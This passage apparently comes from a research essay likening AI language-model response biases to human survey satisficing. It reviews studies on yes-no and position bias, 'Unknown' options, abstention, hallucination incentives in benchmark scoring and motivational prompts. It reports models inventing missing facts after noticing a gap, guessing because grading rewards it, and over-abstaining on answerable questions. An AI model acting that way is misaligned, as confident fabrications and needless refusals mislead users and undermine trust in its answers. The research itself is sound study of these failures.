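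Braun's result still counts against assuming that models acquiesce as people do, because asking for agreement didn't produce more of it. It is weaker evidence that models generally tend to answer "no". The questions were also about law, and many had correct answers, whereas researchers usually study acquiescence with questions about opinions.

Other survey methods have also worked poorly on language models. Asking people to judge detailed descriptions of imaginary job applicants or tenants can reduce their tendency to give socially acceptable answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave such descriptions to eleven models and found no such reduction. The models trained to follow instructions often favored marginalized groups, although less explicit tests still found bias against those groups.

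### Current models still favor particular answers

These effects persist in newer models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models simple questions about likelihood. For example, given that Savir must be at a party, is it true that he would probably be there? The researchers balanced the questions so that a model couldn't do well by favoring one word. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those whose right answer was "no". A model that always says "yes" scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

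Only nine models did better than a coin flip. Most favored one word, but which word varied by model. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, leaned heavily toward "yes", while GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no". Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest level, wherever they could. Their results therefore show that models capable of long reasoning still favor certain words in fast replies, but don't show whether that preference persists after a long trace.

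The form of the negation mattered even more than the choice of word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 percent of the time when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5 percent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". A score that far below chance suggests that the model was more likely reading the question differently than answering carelessly. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" often means "Surely he will be there?", and "yes" is then a reasonable reply. A split ballot works only if both forms of the question mean the same thing.

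A model that says "no" both to "do you approve?" and to "do you oppose?" may favor the word "no", favor the place where "no" appears in the list, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these three factors independently in 1.35 million trials. The trials covered twenty moral dilemmas and ten frontier models, with 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

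On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a bias toward "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91. Huang split this exactly into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for its position. To test whether the model preferred affirming or rejecting, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and swapped which label meant "yes". Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for either.

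GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite profile. Its ordinary yes-no bias was only −0.08, so a standard split ballot would have shown little bias. With neutral labels, however, its lean toward affirming what the question proposed was +0.42, the largest in the study. This is closer to human acquiescence than anything Braun found, and several other recent models showed a smaller version of it. Huang cautions that it isn't flattery, because the questions didn't reveal what a user thought. Yielding to a user who objects is a separate effect. All 23 combinations showed at least one bias that Huang could distinguish from zero, but the mix differed from model to model.

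### Why a changed answer doesn't identify its cause

These format effects match the usual signs of satisficing, but a learned preference for a label or word would produce them too. Some of the best evidence for such preferences comes from questions that more work couldn't have helped the models answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models questions from a US census survey, such as whether "this person" had given birth in the past year, without describing any person. All the models showed a substantial bias in how often they chose A. Averaged over every order of the options, their answers were split almost evenly. A model that chooses A here hasn't passed up a better answer, so it isn't satisficing by the working definition.

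The bias toward A also persisted when the researchers moved A itself to different places in the list. People's order effects depend on position instead. *GYROval* (2026) notes that survey researchers have found that people favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. It also reports that researchers still disagree about the direction of models' option biases, which may depend on the model. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had models grade news summaries on a five-point scale and rotated the order of the scores. An unbiased grader would have picked each position 20 percent of the time, but GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8 percent of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4 percent of the time.

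Some evidence fits satisficing better than a fixed habit of answering A. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) first estimated how likely a model found each option on its own, then shuffled the list. Order changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain, and it mostly moved the choice among the few options the model had rated highest. Weak satisficing would produce a pattern much like this, since the respondent narrows the list and takes the first option that seems acceptable. Strong satisficing, in which the respondent ignores the content, would scatter answers more widely.

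Unfortunately, so would a constant preference that only matters in close calls. Huang describes the effect with a formula:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

p is the probability of choosing one course of action, and θ is how strongly the model favors that course when it rates both courses on a scale. m is the size of the format's effect, which raises p in one form and lowers it in the other. s sets how gradually the choice changes as θ changes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model has no view (θ = 0), the two forms give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If θ is 0.8, they give 0.99 and 0.95. The same m barely changes the answers once the model has a firm view.

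Tjuatja and colleagues found no such link with uncertainty in the older models they tested, which is another reason not to assume that one mechanism explains every format effect.

### Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on

The most useful split-ballot experiment would give the same model both forms of a question and have it answer each one, first with a fast reply and then with a reasoning trace. Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed.

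Huang's experiment is the most thorough. Reasoning reduced the overall yes-no bias by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the bias from position, but the bias from the word remained. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but its bias was 0.19 at the next setting and 0.11 at the highest. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the overall bias barely changed, while the hidden tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

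When asked to reason at the low effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens in 96.5 percent of trials. Comparing "low" with "off" would therefore mostly mean comparing two sets of fast replies.

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a more consistent answer isn't necessarily a better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a task where accuracy can be checked. Qwen 3 4B, a small model, had to pick the better of two chatbot responses, then choose again with their order swapped. Turning reasoning on raised the share of consistent verdicts from 83.4 to 91.3 percent and accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This fits the working definition of satisficing, because the same weights gave better answers when the model did more work. However, a fast reply may have left the model no room to do that work.

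*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took models that normally explained their verdicts and had them give only the verdict. Most became less consistent, but on difficult comparisons some of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or became more so.

In other experiments, reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Tjuatja and colleagues let their models explain an answer before choosing and saw little change. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that position bias grew or reversed direction when four small models reasoned first. In the grading experiment by Xu and colleagues, the bias fell and then rose again as the GPT-OSS models used more reasoning effort.

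Even a clear drop in flips would not show what the reasoning had done. In the example with Huang's formula, moving θ from 0 to 0.8 shrinks the gap between the two forms from 0.46 to 0.04 without changing the format's pull. A trace could do this by working through the question, or by giving the model a firmer view that is no better founded than before. Accuracy on questions with known answers can help distinguish the two, because unfounded confidence would make the answers steadier without making more of them right.

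## Experiments that add a "don't know" option

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, quote a survey respondent who answered "don't know" to a question about the US federal estate tax. A few pages later, the survey repeated the question without that option. The respondent wrote to say that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

That respondent answered "don't know" honestly. According to satisficing theory, many others who give that answer could have formed an opinion but chose the option that took less effort. If the theory is right, removing the option should produce real opinions, rather than the guesses we would expect from people who have none.

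The same dispute arises over language models. When a model declines to give a substantive answer, researchers call it abstention. Many regard abstention as a sign that the model recognizes its limits, but a model might also abstain when it could have worked out the answer. Researchers can check this with questions whose answers are known.

### Honest report or easy exit?

The best-known evidence that people choose "don't know" to avoid the work of answering comes from *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. The option appealed most to people with the least education and to those who put little effort into the survey. People also chose it more often late in the interview and when they answered secretly instead of aloud.

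Less educated people may have fewer opinions about policy, so that result fits both explanations. The increase late in the interview is harder to explain by ignorance. Krosnick and colleagues also tested whether leaving out the option lowered the quality of the answers. If it had forced people to guess, their answers should have been less consistent when the researchers asked again, and less responsive to a meaningful change in the question. They found no decline in either consistency or responsiveness.

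Many survey organizations stopped offering the option, partly because of this work. But the interviews took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone, and most polling has since moved online. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore ran a new experiment with 4,810 American adults from an online panel. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a higher minimum wage and a cut in capital gains tax, and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know".

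As both explanations predict, people used the option when they had it, and those who knew little about politics used it most. To separate the explanations, Elkjær and Wlezien looked at the balance of opinion among everyone else. Suppose 60 percent of the people with an opinion support a policy, but a fifth of the public has no opinion and answers at random when pressed. Measured support is then

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58

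Guesses pull the result toward an even split. Satisficing theory predicts no such shift, because people who choose "don't know" to save effort have opinions much like everyone else's. The balance of opinion changed on some issues, usually by one to three percentage points. Differences between social groups changed more, mainly on obscure issues where one group knew less than the other.

People who had the option and didn't use it were also more confident in their answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because satisficers with vague opinions would also choose "don't know", which would raise the average confidence of the people who remained.

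The effect of offering "don't know" seems to depend on the question. On a familiar issue, it mostly loses opinions that people could have given, while on an obscure one it also removes guesses. To tell which is happening, a researcher needs to know what the respondent could have answered.

### Adding "Unknown" to a logic puzzle

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They used 1,000 logic puzzles, half from FLD, a computer-generated set, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote. Each puzzle lists facts and a conclusion, and the model decides whether the conclusion is true or false. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote out reasoning before each answer.

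When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5 percent of the puzzles. Every puzzle had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects such as science and medicine, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the unrelated word almost as often as "Unknown", within 6.2 points in every comparison. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

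The prompts don't support such a strong claim. Even with the odd words, the instructions asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". A reader who thought a puzzle was undetermined could work out which label to use when the only choices were "True", "False" and "Cerulean". The multiple-choice instructions never mentioned that the answer could be undetermined, which may help explain why those answers hardly changed.

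On these logic puzzles, "Unknown" can be a mistaken answer rather than a refusal to give one. Both collections include other puzzles whose facts don't settle the conclusion, and "Unknown" is the right answer to those. The models chose it for 85.1 percent of them, so they weren't picking it indiscriminately.

A mistake of this kind could still result from satisficing. A model needs only one proof to show that a conclusion is true, but it has to rule out every proof to show that the conclusion is undetermined. If it stops searching early, it will find no proof. In one FLD puzzle, the conclusion was that "Kendra is presidential". Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts and correctly answered "True". With the option, it found the last step of the proof, noticed that no single fact supplied the step before it, and answered "Unknown". Harder puzzles, with longer proofs, also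 got more "Unknown" answers.

(The models may not behave quite like the ones the public uses. Ling and colleagues reached them through a partner company that hosts its own copies, and report that these perform very differently.)

### How much did the models know?

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues went back to the puzzles marked "Unknown" and made the models choose "True" or "False". They were right 66.1 percent of the time. Since a coin flip would get 50 percent, some of this success must be luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the puzzles and guesses at the rest. Then

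0.66 = k + 0.5(1 − k), so k = 0.32

If a language model either knows an answer or has no idea, then it knew the answer in about a third of the cases where it replied "Unknown." But a model that leaned only slightly toward the right answer on every puzzle could also score 66 percent.

The rerun has a more serious problem. Besides removing the option, Ling and colleagues showed the model its earlier attempt, told it to "pay more attention and avoid mistakes", and said that the puzzle "can be reasoned out", which strongly hinted that "Unknown" was wrong. The second try, the encouragement to take care, or the hint could have raised the score.

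A cleaner comparison was already available, because the models had answered the same puzzles in the first experiment without "Unknown" or any encouragement. If they had been guessing at some of them, the guessing formula also predicts what should happen when they stop. A model with accuracy a on true-or-false puzzles knows a share 2a − 1 of the answers. If it says "Unknown" to all the others, its accuracy should fall to exactly that figure:

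| Model and puzzle set | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Predicted accuracy if it stops guessing | Actual accuracy with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
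| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

The predictions are all within four points of the actual figures, so most of the drop in accuracy is what we would expect if the models had been guessing and answered "don't know" instead once that option was available.

Some hidden knowledge probably remains. The models lost 19.8 points of accuracy by choosing "Unknown" on 34.5 percent of the puzzles. If their other answers stayed the same, they had previously been right on 19.8/34.5, or 57 percent, of the puzzles they now answered with "Unknown". Putting 0.57 into the formula gives k = 0.15, about half the estimate from the rerun.

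The share of "Unknown" answers also varied a lot. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" for 69.4 percent of the FLD puzzles, by far the highest rate. But when it had to give an answer, even with the encouragement, it was right only 52.5 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The model mostly couldn't find the answers, even though its high rate of "Unknown" looks the most like avoiding effort.

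Ling and colleagues also argue that the models worked out the right answers in their reasoning and then overrode them. A separate program read the conclusion of each reasoning text. Among the puzzles marked "Unknown", it found the right answer in 40.6 percent of the texts and the opposite answer in 37.4 percent. They concede in the appendix that this is no better than an even split.

The multiple-choice results deserve more suspicion than they got. On a set of logic questions with four options, GPT-5.4-nano was right half the time, yet it chose "Unknown" for 5.6 percent of them. Adding "Unknown" barely lowered the model's accuracy because the model chose it too rarely and kept giving wrong answers instead.

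### Answering questions that have no answer

Models often answer questions they should decline, and the simplest demonstrations use questions with no correct option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models sums such as 0 + 0 with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o picked a wrong answer every time, although it scored 100 percent when one option was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected to 0.1 percent of the questions by default, but to 99 percent when the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed.

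A model that picks A here is following its instructions, and people in a parallel study often did the same. The models are also old. But the experiment shows that a model may need permission to reject a question. Letting the models reason step by step also greatly increased how often they pointed out the problem.

Later research found that reasoning can make things worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a crucial fact. For example, a dog owner states a drug's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain why it matters.

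Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and larger ones did hardly any better than small ones. To isolate the effect of training for reasoning, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained correctly 24 percent less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, where they were better at answering questions that did have answers.

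This comparison is between models with different weights, so the damage could come from the training rather than the reasoning itself. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested a single reasoning model, s1.1, with reasoning limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but correct abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

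The reasoning traces expressed doubt more often than the final answers. Often a trace mentioned that information was missing, but the model then made up a value and gave a definite answer. Telling the models in advance about situations that call for abstaining corrected part of the shortfall.

People can be much better than models at recognizing when a question is unanswerable. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked both about indoor scenes filmed from a robot's point of view. One question was whether a bathroom floor was wet, though the camera had never entered the bathroom. People recognized 91.17 percent of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 42.79 percent.

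### Noticing the gap and carrying on

A comparison from September 2026 suggests that many models have thought enough about an unanswerable question quite early on, so longer reasoning may not stop them from answering it. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families alongside versions trained only to follow instructions. In the prompt, they told the models that information might be missing, and that they should abstain and stop reasoning if it was.

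The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. The instruction-trained models showed the opposite pattern overall, but in only four of the six pairs. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and probably longer, but identifying the missing information took at most about the first quarter of a trace. The models often used the rest to try repeatedly for a solution.

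In a human comparison, 83 participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. They spotted the unanswerable ones imperfectly, but better than the reasoning models did.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a typical case in which a model must calculate the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but is given only the rate after the sixteenth minute. A reasoning model often notes within a few sentences that the opening rate is missing. It then makes one up, repeats its reasoning for thousands of tokens, and gives an exact price. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing fact in its trace, it still invented an answer more than 40 percent of the time.

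When Qwen3-4B was given a two-sentence instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions, its success on them rose from 47.0 to 74.8 percent and its average output fell from 4,524 tokens to 1,647. This is awkward for satisficing theory, which explains worse answers as a way of saving effort. Without the instruction, the model gave worse answers than it could have, but it wrote more to produce them. A final answer that looks like a shortcut may come at the end of a very long trace.

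### More reasoning, fewer admissions of ignorance

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models answerable questions about obscure facts, without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer. They then increased the amount of reasoning.

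At higher effort settings, most models didn't consistently become more accurate, and they often gave more wrong answers, sometimes many more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort. Of the new errors, 95 percent were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort.

Zhao and colleagues think that reasoning can build false confidence. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b wrote that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared, on average, 17.2 percent of the way through high-effort traces and 45.7 percent of the way through low-effort ones. This is weaker evidence, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times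 as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, about nine times out of ten, this was because they declined to answer rather than found the right answer. Both in models that became more cautious and in those that became less cautious, reasoning mainly changed whether the model answered.

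Longer reasoning didn't do more because it can't supply a fact that training didn't leave in the model. A model can multiply two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't deduce a stranger's birthday. Reasoning might help it recall something it half knows, but the results suggest that this was uncommon. On questions about facts like birthdays, "I don't know" is often the best answer the model can give, and a low effort setting can make that answer more likely.

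### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because developers reward them for it. A hallucination is a confident, plausible falsehood from a model. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a popular chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with 0 for abstaining. Developers who choose models or training methods by these scores will therefore tend to prefer the ones that guess.

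*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, reports that most popular tests grade this way. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. However, o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often abstained.

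One remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and "I don't know" 0, then a model with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above 0 only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent.

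The best penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, since a wrong guess matters less in a quiz than on a sign giving an elevator's capacity. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust. In a trial, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but they didn't abstain nearly enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, every model scored worse than it would have by answering "I don't know" to everything.

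The models responded to the stakes, but they were badly overconfident. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will guess too often, even when it is optimizing for the best score.

### Training models to abstain

The same arithmetic applies to the rewards used in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. A natural fix is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent.

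But this fix can also make a model abstain too often. In a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose that early in training, three of four attempts are wrong and one is "I don't know". The scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the average is −0.75. "I don't know" scores well above that, so it becomes more likely. If this happens on enough questions, the model may start to abstain every time. All four attempts then score 0, so none is above average and the model stops learning. *KARL* calls this collapse irreversible.

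Several remedies make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. In *TIAR*, this reward is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts that are right. Abstaining therefore earns 1 if the model always fails and −1 if it always succeeds. The break-even point is still 50 percent, but the model loses more reward for choosing wrongly on either side of it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar reward for models that search for information, and adjusts it during training if the model starts to refuse too much or too little.

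A fixed reward can also work if the developer chooses its size carefully. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of the reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning, which could keep it from continuing a hopeless attempt.

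Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalize what comes after a model has spotted the gap. Their reward for a response is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. Suppose a trace first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and the model correctly abstains. The reward is about 0.92 if the trace ends at sentence 12 and about 0.63 if it ends at sentence 40. A model could raise its reward by delaying any mention of the gap, but in practice the models mostly shortened their traces. On average, the traces became 44 percent shorter and correct abstention rose by roughly 15 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A plain length penalty reduced accuracy by about 9 points.

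Li and Gu needed even less training. They trained Qwen3-4B to respond to the payphone question as it would if told to abstain when information was missing. After ten updates on that one question, its success rate on unanswerable questions in general rose from 47.0 to 86.1 percent. Training on a version that included the missing price brought no such gain. The model could evidently already find gaps and only had to learn to act on them. After training, it also wrongly abstained on 3.2 percent of answerable questions, up from none.

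### Which shortcut is cheaper?

The two shortcuts seem to come from different kinds of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested copies of Tülu models released after each training stage. Training on example answers and human preferences generally increased correct abstention, except when a question left out necessary context. A final stage that rewarded checkable right answers reduced correct abstention. Ling and colleagues found a similar contrast in versions of Olmo-3-7B. Adding an "Unknown" option made the version trained on example answers favor that answer much more strongly, but had little effect on a version trained by reinforcement learning.

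An example shows how grading could produce this pattern, and where real work fits in. Imagine a question that a model has a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly and an 80 percent chance of getting right if it works through it. The work costs 0.3, perhaps because the developer penalizes long answers. The expected scores are:

| Score for a wrong answer | Guess | "Don't know" | Do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
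| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | **0.50** |
| −1 | −0.50 | 0 | **0.30** |
| −3 | −2.00 | **0** | −0.10 |

With no penalty for mistakes, guessing is always better than answering "don't know". It is also better than working out the answer if the effort subtracts 0.7 from the score instead of 0.3. With a penalty of 1, "don't know" is better than guessing, but working is still best if the effort subtracts 0.3. With a penalty of 3, "don't know" is better than working too, because an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right is too risky to justify the effort.

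Under Kalai and colleagues' threshold, a model should answer only if its current chance of being right is high enough, but more work on the question can change that chance. If a developer heavily penalizes wrong answers to discourage guessing, and also penalizes long answers, the model could end up saying "I don't know" to questions it would usually get right if it worked on them.

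## Experiments that try to motivate the model

According to satisficing theory, people put more effort into a question when they care about it or think their answer will be useful. Chatbot users have tried to get the same effect with bribes, threats and pleas. In late 2023, a social media post suggested that models respond better when users offer a tip. That winter, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, along with the warning "I won't tip by the way." Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, later said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

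Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) checked such claims in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* They gave five models 198 very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question 25 times with every prompt. Eight of the prompts added an incentive, such as a trillion-dollar tip or "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!"

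None of the incentives reliably helped. Testing five models with eight incentives gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each test. Only 5 were statistically significant on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions, and some of these were losses. The biggest gain, nearly 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash in engineering, came from a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. But the story also mentioned a predecessor who had been killed for not validating their work, an implicit hint to check the answer. A fake email threatening to shut the model down made some scores drop sharply, because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

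Accuracy on single questions changed by as much as 36 points, which Meincke and colleagues took as a sign that prompts can have large, unpredictable effects. Chance may explain much of this variation. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/25), or about 14 points. Among thousands of comparisons, a few differences of 36 points would be unsurprising.

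Emotional appeals have done no better in recent tests. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, anger or another emotion before questions from six tests. On arithmetic word problems, a DeepSeek model scored 95.0 percent with the plain question and between 94.6 and 95.4 percent with the emotional ones. Rewording the problem lowered the score more, to 88.4 percent in the worst case. Emotional sentences had larger effects on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) likewise found that emotional additions changed accuracy by about 2 percent at most.

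All of these recent tests used questions with right answers. A tip or a plea might have more effect on an essay, which can nearly always be improved.

### Asking a model how motivated it is

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of tasks, 1,305 in all, including writing a mystery story, explaining code and counting from one to a billion. Five models rated how motivated they were to do each task, on a scale up to 100, and did the tasks in separate sessions. GPT-4o then scored the results from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including completeness and creativity.

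The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. Their correlation with judged performance was between 0.33 and 0.41, and with answer length between 0.18 and 0.30, depending on when the question about motivation was asked and how it was worded. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in common, which is 11 to 17 percent for performance and 3 to 9 percent for length.

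The paper appeared in March 2026 and tested models that were already old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models. None of them was built for long reasoning. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

A more basic problem is that a motivation rating could really be a forecast of success. The tasks included 169 that required physical action, which a language model can't perform, and 70 that it ought to refuse. Explanations for the lowest ratings often included words like "capable", "physical" and "illegal". If a model gives low ratings to tasks it can't do, and then does them badly, its ratings will correlate with performance even if motivation has no effect. The same objection appears in the discussion under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a 2026 blog post about a competing experiment.

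When Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate the components of motivation separately, confidence in completing the task had a correlation of 0.78 with overall motivation. Interest had a correlation of 0.93, so the motivation ratings probably aren't just forecasts of success. But the models gave all these ratings in a single reply, with overall motivation last, so the earlier ratings could have influenced it. The highest correlation with performance, 0.41, came from ratings that models gave after finishing a task. By then they could see their own answers and may have been grading them.

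Changing the motivation while keeping the task the same avoids this problem. Nahum and colleagues did this by putting one of ten short messages before each task. These are the averages across the five models:

| Message before the task | Self-rated motivation before the task | Judged performance (1–7) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84 | 5.39 | 534 |
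| Purpose | 85 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 84 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82 | 5.33 | 524 |
| $1,000 reward | 82 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Threatened loss of money | 91 | 5.18 | 569 |
| The task is futile | 68 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Legacy | 79 | 5.15 | 412 |
| The task is meaningless | 56 | 5.00 | 381 |
| Punishment | 87 | 4.87 | 411 |

Calling a task futile or meaningless lowered performance in every model. This resembles a survey interviewer hinting that careful answers aren't necessary. However, the futility message included the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that did less may simply have followed the suggestion.

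All eight messages meant to motivate the models raised their ratings, but none raised their average performance. I find only one significant improvement across the 40 combinations of model and motivating message, a 0.07-point increase in Gemini 2.0 Flash's score with the competition message.

 

Punishment raised the ratings by 12 points but lowered performance more than either discouraging message did. If the ratings measured something that drives a model's work, performance should have risen with them.

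Nahum and colleagues argue that averages hide real differences between models, and that motivating messages raised effort more than quality. But the same judge scored both effort and quality, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the effort score is hardly a separate measure of work. Length is a more independent measure, but they cut answers off at 1,000 tokens, which would hide any extra work beyond that point.

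The messages had a much clearer effect on which tasks the models chose. When told to do one of two tasks, models picked the one with a $1,000 reward 81 percent of the time, and the one described as futile only 12.5 percent of the time. But the reward lowered their average performance when they did the work.

### Telling a model to try harder

A direct request for better work is more effective than a reward, at least for some kinds of writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese passages into English. The models wrote without a reasoning trace. For each comparison, a model did the same task under two prompts, and three other models judged which result was better without seeing the prompts.

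In one comparison, half the prompts ended with an exhortation. The version for essays began "Do not produce a default or merely adequate essay" and asked for the strongest essay the model could write. This is very nearly an instruction not to satisfice, and the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time. The table gives the results for this and three other changes to the prompt, where 50 percent would mean no difference:

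| Change to the prompt | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation added | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Success funds something the model prefers, instead of something it ranks low | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
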